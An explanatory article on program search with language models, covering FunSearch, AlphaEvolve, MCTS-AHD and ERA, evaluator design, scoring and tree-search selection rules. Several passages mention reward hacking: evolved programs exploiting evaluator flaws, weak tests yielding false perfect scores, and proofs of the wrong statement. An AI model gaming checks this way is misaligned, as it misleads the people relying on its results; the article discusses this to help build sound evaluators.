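# Program search with language models, tree search and evolution: how the pipelines are built and where they fail

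## What these pipelines do and where they came from

Program search with language models produces computer programs automatically. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and a search procedure selects which of the existing programs the model should work on next. This cycle repeats hundreds of times in some systems and about a million times in others. Researchers use the method on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding a good one, such as scheduling rules, forecasting models, numerical code and some constructions in pure mathematics. The search procedure usually comes from one of two older fields, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary computation, or from a mixture of the two.

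### One loop from start to finish

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rules are first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which takes the fullest bin that can still hold the item. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used a system called FunSearch to look for a better rule in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote by hand a program that, for each item, calls a function to give every bin a priority and puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. The language model rewrites only that function, and the search starts from best fit.

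A candidate is a complete program that the model proposes, and the evaluator is the code and data used to run and score it. For FunSearch's most readable bin-packing rule, the evaluator held 20 random instances of 120 items, with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150 (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025, *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*). The evaluator packs the instances with the candidate's rule and combines the results into one score, which FunSearch stores with the candidate in a database. FunSearch does not store candidates that crash, overrun the time limit or return something invalid.

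FunSearch then uses a selection rule to choose which stored programs to build on. The rule groups programs that scored identically on every instance and draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is the temperature. The smaller T is, the more the draws concentrate on the highest-scoring groups. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

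The pipeline then asks the model for a new program, and each way of asking is called an operator. A mutation starts from one program, and a crossover starts from two or more. FunSearch uses crossover. Its prompt contains two stored functions, the weaker labelled version 0 and the stronger version 1, followed by the header of a version 2 for the model to complete. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two parents gave better results than one, with diminishing returns beyond that. The new function goes to the evaluator, and the loop repeats.

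The search ended with a rule that Herrmann and Pallez call c12. It scores each bin only by the gap that would remain after the item is placed. Gaps of 7 or less get a priority of 1 or more, with the smallest gaps highest. Gaps from 8 to 21 get between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger gets 0.99. If an item of size 50 arrives and two open bins have 60 and 90 units left, best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which no later item can fill because the smallest item has size 20. Under c12 the first bin gets 0.95 and the second 0.99, so the item goes into the second bin and leaves 40 usable units. On a standard benchmark with instances of the training size, FunSearch used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, against 5.81% for best fit. On the benchmark's largest instances the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%.

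Herrmann and Pallez dispute how much of a discovery this was. They replaced c12 with a two-line rule that uses best fit if it leaves a gap below 7 and otherwise picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Over 1,000 instances of 500 items, this rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by one bin in the rest. They also found that best fit beats c12 when there are fewer than about 90 items, and that their own simple rule, which has two adjustable numbers, is more efficient than the evolved rules and works on a wider range of instances. They could find no earlier work on item sizes with this kind of lower limit, so FunSearch had been compared with general-purpose rules on a problem nobody had specifically tried to solve. The improvement over best fit is still real, but this kind of search optimizes the evaluator's score, and a high score doesn't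 show that the winning program contains a new idea or even does the intended task. The program may instead exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Monte Carlo tree search in games

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from game playing. Rémi Coulom named it in 2006, and it became widely known through AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each node stores how often the search has visited it and how many of those visits ended in a win.

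The search repeats four steps. Selection starts at the root and walks down the tree, taking the most promising child each time, until it reaches a position with untried moves. Expansion adds one of those moves as a new node. Simulation, also called a playout or rollout, plays the game from there to the end with random or quickly chosen moves, which gives a win or a loss. Backup carries the result up to the root, adding a visit to every node on the path and a win to the nodes of the side that won.

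"Most promising" has a precise meaning. In the rule called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, the search takes the child with the largest value of

w/n + C·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the child, w the number of wins among them, N the number of visits to the parent, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The left-hand term is the win rate. The right-hand term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the child collects visits. Take a parent with 100 visits and two moves, one with 60 wins in 80 visits and the other with 10 wins in 20. With C at its textbook value of √2, the stronger move gets 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09 and the weaker one gets 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the search goes to the weaker move next. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

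### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. It scores every member, selects parents, favoring high scorers, and makes offspring from them by crossover and mutation. Offspring then replace weak members, and the cycle repeats. Many versions also copy the few best members, called the elite, unchanged into the next generation.

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose population consists of programs. It classically represents each program as a tree of operations. Crossover cuts a random branch from one parent and inserts it into the other, and mutation replaces a random branch with a randomly generated one. A well-known weakness is premature convergence, in which the population fills up with near-copies of one decent solution and crossover among them produces little new. FunSearch counters this by dividing the population into islands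 that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

The case for adding a tree is that populations discard programs that refinement might have improved. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, point out that a population of fixed size admits a new program only if it beats the worst program already there. A program with a new idea but badly set constants often fails that test and is lost before it can be refined. A tree keeps every program as a node, and the exploration bonus brings the search back to neglected ones. This argument is strongest against small populations and weaker against FunSearch, which stores every working candidate until its island is emptied and gives weak ones some chance of selection.

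Evolution adds a way to combine programs. In a plain search tree each node has one parent, so a good trick in one branch never reaches another. Crossover can put programs from two branches in one prompt and ask the model for a third that uses both. Selection by score also directs more of the model's calls to refining programs that already work well, which produces most of the small gains.

### What changes when the nodes are programs

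MCTS does not carry over unchanged, because program search lacks three things that games provide.

A program has no fixed list of next moves, unlike a Go position, which has at most 361 legal moves that a search can try before it goes deeper. The language model can always write another variant of the same parent, so no node is ever fully explored. Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), handles this by keeping every node open and choosing from the whole tree instead of walking down from the root. Zheng and colleagues still walk down from the root but use progressive widening, which lets a node have more children only as its visit count grows.

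Unlike a chess move, a move in program search also has no fixed outcome. The same prompt sent twice to a language model gives two different programs, one of which may crash while the other may be the best so far, so one bad child program is weak evidence against its parent. Whole runs vary too. Only four of FunSearch's 140 attempts at one hard mathematical construction reached the record size.

Finally, there are no rollouts. In a game, MCTS has to play out an unfinished position to estimate its value. A candidate here is a finished program that can be run and scored directly, so a call to the evaluator replaces the simulation step. Every node is therefore a possible answer, and ERA returns the highest-scoring program found anywhere in the tree, whereas a game-playing program would return the most visited first move. Evaluation is often slow, however, and can take minutes per program, so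 each visit uses more of the available time than a quick playout does.

### From genetic programming to ERA

Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950, and John Koza's work from the late 1980s turned genetic programming into a field. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite work by Edmund Burke and others in which evolved bin-packing rules matched first fit in 2006 and best fit in 2007, and beat best fit in 2010 once the rules included a memory of earlier items. But a person had to choose the building blocks and permitted edits for each new problem, and most random edits to code are useless. A language model trained on large amounts of human code removes much of that work, because it can rewrite a program in plausible ways without a list of permitted edits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit Lehman and colleagues with first showing that a language model paired with an automatic scorer could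 keep improving its own programs.

FunSearch appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. Its main result was a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before, along with a short program that generates it. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three values per dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. A run took on the order of a million samples from a fast, fairly weak model, with 15 processes querying the model and 150 scoring the output. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) described a much smaller set-up, with populations of ten heuristics, in which the model evolves a written description of each idea together with its code.

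Program search moved from single functions to larger programs in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast model for breadth, a stronger one for depth, automatic evaluators, and a database from which an evolutionary algorithm picks programs for the next prompts. The system can edit entire codebases. It found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, improving on Strassen's 1969 method, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Independent developers soon built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google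 offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

Tree search entered the field in early 2025. Zheng and colleagues presented MCTS-AHD as the first tree search for designing heuristics with language models. It combined tree search with evolution, growing its tree through mutation and crossover prompts. AIDE (2025) applied tree search to machine-learning code, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) adapted it to automated research, where later experiments start from programs already in the tree. Aygün and colleagues released the ERA preprint in September 2025. Their tree search produced 40 methods for combining single-cell genetic data that beat every published method on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that outperformed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast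 of COVID-19 hospital admissions in a retrospective test. *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026. The same day, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced wider access to Computational Discovery, an experimental Google tool that combines ERA with AlphaEvolve.

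## Writing the evaluator and its score

AlphaEvolve and its open-source relatives provide the search procedure and the calls to the model. The user supplies a starting program and the evaluator, and much of the human work goes into the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, reports that preparation usually took up to a few hours per problem. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an AlphaEvolve project in algebraic geometry, the slowest part was redesigning the evaluator until its score matched the mathematical goal.

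### Tasks that suit the method

A task suits program search if a program can express the answer, a computer can score programs without human help, and the score rises gradually as programs improve. Scoring must also take little enough time and compute to repeat hundreds of times.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling cloud jobs and balancing load across graphics processors (GPUs). They used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, all open-source frameworks. Runs of 100 iterations took one to eight hours and cost at most $30. The frameworks did best when the improvement was confined to one small, self-contained piece of code, such as a scheduler. Problems that need coordinated changes across several modules remained difficult. Cheng and colleagues also expect the method to help less on problems that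 existing solvers can handle directly, such as integer linear programs.

The more candidates a search needs, the faster it has to score each one. FunSearch drew millions of samples, so each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can evaluate each candidate for hours on many machines in parallel.

Very fast scoring causes a different problem. If a computer can check a mathematical object in a microsecond, an ordinary local search will test millions of objects during a single call to the model. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each candidate is therefore a search program rather than an object. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and that object's score becomes the candidate's score. Later candidates start from the best object found so far. One slow model call then yields many fast evaluations,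 though the chain of search programs that produced the final object can be hard to interpret.

### What stays fixed and what the model may change

Most pipelines freeze part of the code. *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, marks the regions that the model may edit and freezes everything else. The frozen code calls the edited code, so the function's name and its input and output formats must also stay the same. The prompt in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes this as a contract, in which the evaluator will call one function that takes a search query and returns a ranked list of documents.

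How much code to expose to the model is a matter of judgment. On a data-transfer problem, Cheng and colleagues found that a prompt exposing the simulator's internals led the model to waste iterations on irrelevant implementation details. A bare function signature and a few helper functions worked better. On the GPU load-balancing problem, the model had too many library functions available and replaced custom operations with library calls, which gave trivial speedups. They advise restricting library access when the goal is a new algorithm.

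*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) looked for rules that choose which stored intermediate results a language model should drop when memory runs short. Its second version narrowed the editable region to the scoring expression and listed every available input there, so that the model could refer to the inputs by name. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) instead let the model edit the whole program in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their evaluator overwrote the data selection and the loss function (the measure of prediction error) at run time. This guards against programs that exploit the evaluator, but it also rules out any real improvement to the loss function.

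### Giving the search something to climb

In this made-up example, a program has to schedule ten jobs, which should all finish by their deadlines. The starting program gets four done on time, and the model proposes three changes.

| Program | Jobs on time | Total lateness | Pass/fail score | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 10 | 90 min | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | 4 of 10 | 60 min | 0 | 0.4 |
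| B | 6 of 10 | 75 min | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 140 min | 0 | 0.3 |

All four programs get the same pass/fail score, so the selection rule has no basis for choosing among them. Suppose each call to the model has a one-in-five chance of getting one more job done on time and otherwise makes things worse. If the score is the share of jobs done on time, the search keeps each improvement, so it needs about five calls per improvement and about 30 for the six missing jobs. With the pass/fail score, it needs six improvements in a row, which has a probability of (1/5)⁶, or about 1 in 15,600.

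The table also shows that graded scores can rank programs differently. Program A cut the total lateness by a third without raising the share on time. Total lateness is the smoother measure, but it ranks A above B, which may be wrong if missing a deadline by one minute is as bad as missing it by an hour.

Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores for this reason. They also recommend giving a program that breaks a rule a reduced score instead of zero, so that later candidates can reuse its sound parts. The penalty still has to be large enough that no invalid program can win. In their job-scheduling task, a policy was valid only if it met every deadline, and the evaluator graded valid policies by cost savings. Their evidence for smooth scores consists of examples like this one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve excelled where the score was smooth enough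 to improve step by step and sometimes struggled elsewhere. In some problems, a continuous score worked better than a discrete one.

### Noise

The evaluator should also give the same program the same score each time. Cheng and colleagues had to isolate their load-balancing runs from other work on the same machines, because running time was part of the score and depended on the hardware.

Some noise comes from the task itself. One of the ten tasks was to tune the rules that control network traffic in a simulator, where data flows started at random moments within a 10-millisecond window. GEPA tests each proposal on a small sample before running the full evaluation, and on this task it rejected 89–97% of proposals. Its three runs with GPT-5 all scored 68.97, the same as the published human design, while OpenEvolve's averaged 92.24. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarizes what has worked and adds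 the summary to later prompts. On this task the summaries presented lucky early results as real patterns, and identical runs finished 14.71 points apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest scoring each candidate several times and using the median, which multiplies the number of evaluations.

### One number or several

The selection rule usually needs a single number, but users often care about several measures. The simplest solution is to select on one measure and record the rest. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that looks for regions in spatial data. Its evaluator returns five measures, but the search uses only the Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings. The other four can be used to check the winning program.

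A weighted sum combines several measures into one score, but its weights implicitly set how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was 0.95 times the reuse rate plus 0.05/(1 + running time). Cutting the running time from 3 seconds to 1 adds 0.0125 to this score, the same as raising the reuse rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Whether those two gains should count equally depends on how the program will be used, and Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to set such weights for load balancing.

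Scores that multiply measurements have the same problem. Jin and colleagues multiplied the time per training step by the final loss, with lower being better, but the contest only accepts programs whose loss is at most 3.28. A program that is 2% faster with a 1% higher loss improves the product but can exceed the loss limit, so the limit needs its own check.

*EvoRank* keeps a Pareto archive instead of fixing the weights in advance. The archive holds every program that no other program beats on one objective while at least matching it on the rest. The three objectives are revenue and two measures of ranking quality, and *EvoRank* uses a combined score only to break ties. The drawback is that the search has more possible parents and favors any one of them less strongly.

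### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Many candidates are clearly bad, so fully evaluating each one wastes time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve accepts sets of tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next set only if it does well on the earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues propose the same approach for systems research, starting with a rough cost formula, then using simulators and finally the real system. The simulators can be small, and theirs for load balancing had 168 lines of code.

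If the true test is impractical to run often, the first stage can be an approximation. In *Janus* (2026), the language model also writes the approximate evaluators. The system fits their adjustable numbers to the real results collected so far and uses the same results to choose which evaluators to keep.

When candidates are scored on only some of the tests, the choice of tests affects how reliably the better candidate ranks first. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, compared ways of scoring evolved scaffolds, which are programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools, on 60 of 300 test items. For pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by no more than 0.03, scoring each candidate on its own random draw of items put the better one first 62.6% of the time. Scoring every candidate on the same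 informative items, which some candidates solve and others fail, did so 73.2% of the time.

The reason is statistical. If two candidates have item-score variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the variance of the difference between their average scores on k shared items is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)/k

When two programs are scored on separately drawn items, the covariance term disappears from the variance of the difference between their mean scores. If each program's per-item score has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance on shared items is 0.2, the standard deviation of the difference over 60 items is about 0.04 with shared items and 0.09 with separate ones. The covariance is usually large because evolved programs descend from one another and tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

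A second mistake is comparing a score on selected items with a score on the full set. Luo and colleagues test the first ten candidates on every item, use the results to fit a statistical model of how hard each item is, and then estimate a full score from each partial score. After the search, they run further tests only on the leading candidates. Across four benchmarks and two frameworks, this method used about half as many item tests as full evaluation and gave a higher average result in most settings.

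### Time limits and crashes

Every evaluator needs a time limit, because some candidates never finish. The limit in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* is 100 seconds. Deciding what to do with a candidate that overruns or crashes is harder. FunSearch throws it away, which is simple and sensible when new samples are easy to generate. *AdaEva* (2026) tests candidates in part and eliminates the weak ones early. It keeps the failures for variety, gives them a score of minus infinity, and labels each one in the prompt as crashed or eliminated.

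A third option is to ask the model to repair the candidate. Jin and colleagues run each candidate briefly to catch errors and allow up to three repairs before the full training run. When Cheng and colleagues added automatic retries to OpenEvolve, a retry turned a table-reordering candidate that had hit the 600-second limit into one that finished in 2.6 seconds and was the best program of its run. On another task, repairing a syntax error led to a final score 1.1 times as high. These are two selected successes, but a repair is quick compared with a long evaluation, so one or two attempts are a reasonable default.

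### A worked case: finding gravitational waves

*Automated Algorithmic Discovery for Scientific Computing through LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search* (Wang and Zeng, 2025) combines most of these choices in one objective. The task is to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. Each candidate program receives recordings from two detectors, at Hanford and Livingston in the United States, and returns a table with the time of each suspected event, a confidence value and a timing uncertainty.

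The evaluator scores each program across a range of confidence thresholds. A pass/fail score on each event would be a poor measure, because any program can catch more signals by raising more false alarms. At each threshold, the evaluator counts the false alarms on pure noise and calculates the sensitive distance, which is how far away the program can reliably detect a source. The score is the area under the curve of distance against false alarms per month, between 4 and 1,000 false alarms a month. The lower limit comes from the data, because the search used seven days of recordings and one false alarm in seven days is about 4.3 a month.

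Wang and Zeng write this area as an integral over the false-alarm rate, but their published scores fit a logarithmic axis. One program with a constant distance of 1,932 megaparsecs scored 4,559, which is 1,932 × 2.36, and the range from 4.3 to 1,000 false alarms a month has a logarithmic width of log₁₀(1000/4.3), or 2.37. Anyone who copied the formula as written would be using a linear axis, where 90% of the range lies between 100 and 1,000 false alarms a month, so the score would mostly reward performance at error rates too high to be useful. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step equal weight.

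Three limits apply alongside the score. A reported event time may differ from the true time by at most 0.2 seconds, the program must finish within a maximum computing time, and the model gets at most three attempts to fix a failing program. Each evaluation took 10–20 minutes, and five runs needed 877 evaluations.

The timing limit is looser than physics requires. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the detectors, and the usual allowance is 15. Wang and Zeng compared limits from 0.02 to 1 second by rescoring all 877 programs on the search data and on a separate day of recordings. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.640 at 0.02 seconds, 0.840 at 0.2 seconds and 0.836 at 1 second. The strictest limit made the score a worse guide to performance on new data, and loosening the limit beyond 0.2 seconds made almost no difference. The test supports the chosen limit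 only after the fact, because the programs came from the searches themselves.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A selection rule such as UCT adds an exploration bonus to a program's score, so the scale of the scores affects which program the search picks. In the earlier game example the bonuses were 0.34 and 0.68. If two programs score 3,000 and 5,000, as in the gravitational-wave task, bonuses of that size are too small to matter and the search always picks the higher-scoring program. If they score 0.940 and 0.945, the bonuses outweigh the difference in score and the search picks the less visited program. Without rescaling the scores, the user would have to choose a new exploration constant for every task.

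Min-max rescaling, which Wang and Zeng use, replaces a score s with (s − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores so far, so every value lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the relative size of the gaps, but one extreme value distorts it. If a crash counts as −1,000,000, programs scoring 3,000 and 5,000 become 0.998 and 1, which leaves almost no difference to guide the search, so failed programs should be left out of the calculation. Rescaled values also change during the search. With a minimum of 1,000, a program at 3,000 drops from 1 to 0.5 when a new best reaches 5,000.

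Rank rescaling sorts the N programs and gives the worst 0, the next 1/(N − 1), and so on up to 1 for the best. Outliers don't distort the result, and changing the units doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same. Ranks discard the size of an improvement, so a breakthrough may move a program up by the same number of places as a tiny gain. They also turn noise into apparent differences when many programs have almost equal scores.

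### What the model reads besides the score

FunSearch showed its model only earlier programs. Newer systems add text from the evaluator, which can show the model where a program lost points. Jin and colleagues give the model the time spent in each part of the training program and the 15 slowest GPU and processor operations. The *AdaEva* prompt breaks the score down by type of test problem and states that all surviving candidates were tested on the same instances, so the model can compare them directly.

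Cheng and colleagues tested how much detail the feedback should include on their cloud-scheduling task. With only the total cost as feedback, the search reduced costs by 7.7%. Adding the five worst scenarios increased the reduction to 13.0%, while a full breakdown of every scenario gave 10.2%. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting, meaning programs that fit the test cases instead of the task. The evidence that a lot of detail hurts is weaker than the evidence that some detail helps. Across the three frameworks, repeated runs on this task had standard deviations of up to about 5% of the average cost, which is more than the gap between 13.0% and 10.2%.

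Wrong feedback can be worse than none. In one task, ShinkaEvolve's summaries correctly noted that greedy methods had stalled and suggested a better approach. In the data-transfer task, they recommended reusing network links to save money without accounting for the resulting congestion, and scores fell.

### Exact checkers

In some tasks the evaluator can be a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This removes noise and the need to trust a finite set of test cases. But it also brings back the pass/fail problem, because a proof is either right or wrong.

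*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) partly avoids that problem by checking unfinished code. It writes programs together with proofs in the languages Dafny and Coq and runs the checker after each new line or command where possible. It adds passing fragments to the search tree with a score of +1 and drops failing ones with a score of −1, since nothing added later can repair them. The +1 is optimistic because it means only that no error has appeared yet. On 15 problems, with 5,000 tokens (word pieces) of model output allowed for each, the success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than when the model repeatedly wrote whole programs.

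The checker accepts any valid proof, even if it proves the wrong statement. For example, a model asked to show that a function is always positive might prove only that it is never negative. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore add a second statement, hidden from the model, that expresses the required property and relies on the model's proof. This statement fails if the model proved something else. A person still has to write the hidden statement correctly.

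Mathematical constructions have a similar gap. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a circle-packing evaluator that takes the proposed centers, computes the radius they allow and returns it as the score. If correct, this evaluator can determine whether a given packing is valid, but a pattern that holds for every tested size still needs a proof. To close the gap, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* accepts either a proof that a computer can check or an expert's certification of the result. For one problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

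In the algebraic-geometry project, some candidates reached a perfect score only because the tests were weak or the scoring was flawed. The researchers could spot this because AlphaEvolve's interface let them inspect the results.

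## Choosing which program to extend next

After the evaluator scores a program, the selection rule determines which program goes into the next prompt. Most rules use only each program's score, the number of times the search has already extended it, and its place in the tree. If a rule always picks the highest-scoring program, the search keeps refining it long after the refinements have stopped helping, while spreading calls evenly wastes most of them on weak programs. The rule must also set how many children each program gets, since the model can always write another.

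### Walking down the tree with UCT

Zheng and colleagues keep the walk from the root that game programs use. At each node, their system MCTS-AHD calculates a value for every child c:

UCT(c) = (Q(c) − q_min)/(q_max − q_min) + λ·√(ln(N + 1)/n)

Here Q(c) is the child's quality value, q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest quality values found so far, N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the child, and λ is the exploration factor. The search moves to the child for which the formula gives the largest value and repeats this until it reaches a program with no children, which the model then extends. The first term is the min-max rescaling from the previous section, which lets Zheng and colleagues start λ at 0.1 for every task.

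Q(c) starts as the program's own score. When the search adds programs below it, the backup step sets each ancestor's value to the highest value among its children, and its visit count to the sum of its children's counts. Game programs average the results instead. Suppose branch A contains programs scoring 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, and branch B contains three programs scoring 0.50. Averaging gives A 0.40 and B 0.50, so the search would choose B. Taking the highest score gives A 0.90. This is the better method here because the search returns only its best program, so failed attempts in the same branch do no harm. The drawback is that it also passes a wrongly inflated score up to the root.

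As published, MCTS-AHD takes the maximum over a program's children only. A program that scores 0.70 and has children at 0.50 and 0.40 therefore counts as 0.50 in comparisons higher in the tree, so the search becomes less likely to return to a program that the model has failed to improve. The 0.70 program can still be the final result, because MCTS-AHD outputs the best program found anywhere in the tree.

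The walk ends only at programs without children, so a program that has been extended once would never get another child. Progressive widening reopens it. During the walk, the search gives a node a new child whenever

N^α ≥ number of children

with α set to 0.5. A program with three children gets a fourth at 9 visits, one with four gets a fifth at 16, and one with ten gets an eleventh at 100. The tree therefore grows wide only where the search spends much of its time. With α = 0 a program would stop at two children, and with α = 1 almost every visit would add one. Zheng and colleagues also have a practical reason for returning to old programs. Their prompts for these extra children include other good programs found so far, so the same parent gets a different prompt later in the search.

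The exploration factor falls in a straight line as the search uses up its evaluations:

λ = λ₀·(T − t)/T

where λ₀ is 0.1, T is the total number of evaluations and t is the number used so far. With 1,000 evaluations, λ is 0.05 halfway through and 0.01 after 900. The search therefore looks around early and concentrates on its best branches late. The schedule requires a fixed budget. If a user decides at the end to continue for another 1,000 evaluations, λ jumps from 0 back to 0.05. In tests with either widening or decay removed, the system produced worse heuristics for the traveling salesman problem.

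For example, a parent has 9 visits and three children, which score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The scores 0.80 and 0.30 are also the highest and lowest in the search, so rescaling turns the three scores into 1, 0.6 and 0.

| Child | Score | Visits | Rescaled score | UCT, λ = 0.1 | UCT, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 1.62 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 1.52 |

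For child B, the square root is √(ln 10/2) = 1.07, so its value is 0.6 + 0.107 at λ = 0.1 and 0.6 + 1.07 at λ = 1. The search picks A at λ = 0.1 and B at λ = 1, switching at λ = 0.88. The parent also passes the widening test, since 9^0.5 = 3 and it has three children, so it gets a fourth child in the same round.

With λ₀ = 0.1 and the decaying schedule, the exploration bonus of a child with a single visit never exceeds about 0.19 over a run of 1,000 evaluations. UCT alone will therefore almost never select a program that trails its best sibling by more than a fifth of the full score range. Child B trails by 0.4, so UCT would not select it unless the scores changed.

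The amount of exploration also depends on the worst program in the search. If some early candidate had scored −2, the same three children would rescale to 1, 0.93 and 0.82. With λ fixed at 0.1, the search would turn to B after seven more unsuccessful visits to A. Anyone reusing the published λ₀ should therefore check the spread of rescaled scores among working programs.

### ERA's flat rule

ERA drops the walk. At each step it calculates one value for every program u in the whole tree T and extends the program with the highest. Aygün and colleagues define the value as

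(rank(u) − 1)/(|T| − 1) + c·(1/|T|)·√N_total/(1 + V(u))

The first term is the rank rescaling from the previous section, where rank(u) is 1 for the worst program and |T| for the best. If the tree holds only one program, the term is 1. V(u) is the program's visit count, N_total is the sum of all visit counts, and c is the exploration constant. Aygün and colleagues tuned c on Kaggle data-science competitions and found that 1 works well.

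The formula comes from PUCT, the rule in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. AlphaZero multiplies each move's exploration bonus by a prior, which is a neural network's estimate of how promising the move is. ERA has no such network, so it gives every program the same prior, 1/|T|.

Each new program starts with one visit and adds one visit to every ancestor, so V(u) is the number of programs in the branch that starts at u, including u. In a made-up example, the starting program scores 0.50 and has two children, a at 0.70 and b at 0.60, and a has a child c at 0.65. The model then writes three more children for a, which score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.58.

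| Programs in tree | Visits to a | Value of a | Value of c | Extended next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.24 | 1.02 | a |
| 5 | 3 | 1.17 | 1.08 | a |
| 6 | 4 | 1.12 | 1.11 | a |
| 7 | 5 | 1.10 | 1.13 | c |

After three failures, the search moves to c, although a still has the best score. The bonus for a shrank as its visits grew, and c moved up the ranking because every failed child ranked below it.

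In a large tree the bonus is smaller. Suppose a tree has 500 programs at a mean depth of 9, counting the root as depth 0. Each program contributes one visit to itself and one to each of its ancestors, for a total of 500 × 10 = 5,000 visits. A program that the search has never extended has V = 1, so its bonus is (1/500)·√5,000/2 = 0.07. One rank place is worth 1/499, so the bonus equals about 35 places. The search therefore chooses a fresh program over a heavily extended leader only if no more than about 34 programs outscore the fresh one.

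For a tree with mean depth d, the bonus of a fresh program is

(c/2)·√((1 + d)/|T|)

If the mean depth stays about the same, the bonus for a fresh program falls as the tree grows, so ERA becomes greedier over time without needing to know the budget in advance. The bonus is larger in deeper trees, which makes ERA more likely to try other programs when it has kept extending a single line. In a 500-program tree, the bonus would be 0.35 if every program had extended the one before it, and 0.03 if all the others were direct children of the root.

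Aygün and colleagues describe their method, ERA, as closer to Flat-UCB than to MCTS. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a family of rules for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. UCT applies such a rule at every node on the way down the tree, so the search reaches a program only if it first selects every one of that program's ancestors. A flat rule compares all the programs directly, so a poor parent doesn't make a good program less likely to be chosen. ERA uses a flat rule because a program never runs out of possible children. ERA also has no value estimates to pass up the tree. Aygün and colleagues mention computing mean values with the tree, but in their pseudocode each program keeps its own score, and only visit counts are passed to its ancestors.

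The method was hard to identify from the submitted paper. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) that *Nature* published, one referee objected that the discussion of PUCT was superficial, and another could not tell whether the search was an evolution strategy, a beam search or a standard tree search. The published paper explains that beam search keeps a few programs at each depth and permanently discards the rest, and a simple evolution strategy discards earlier generations, whereas ERA can return to any program it has scored. In Google Research's reference code, *ERA*, the procedure is named Flat UCB Tree Search. It extends one program per iteration and needs two functions from the user, one that generates a new program from an old one and one that runs and scores the new program.

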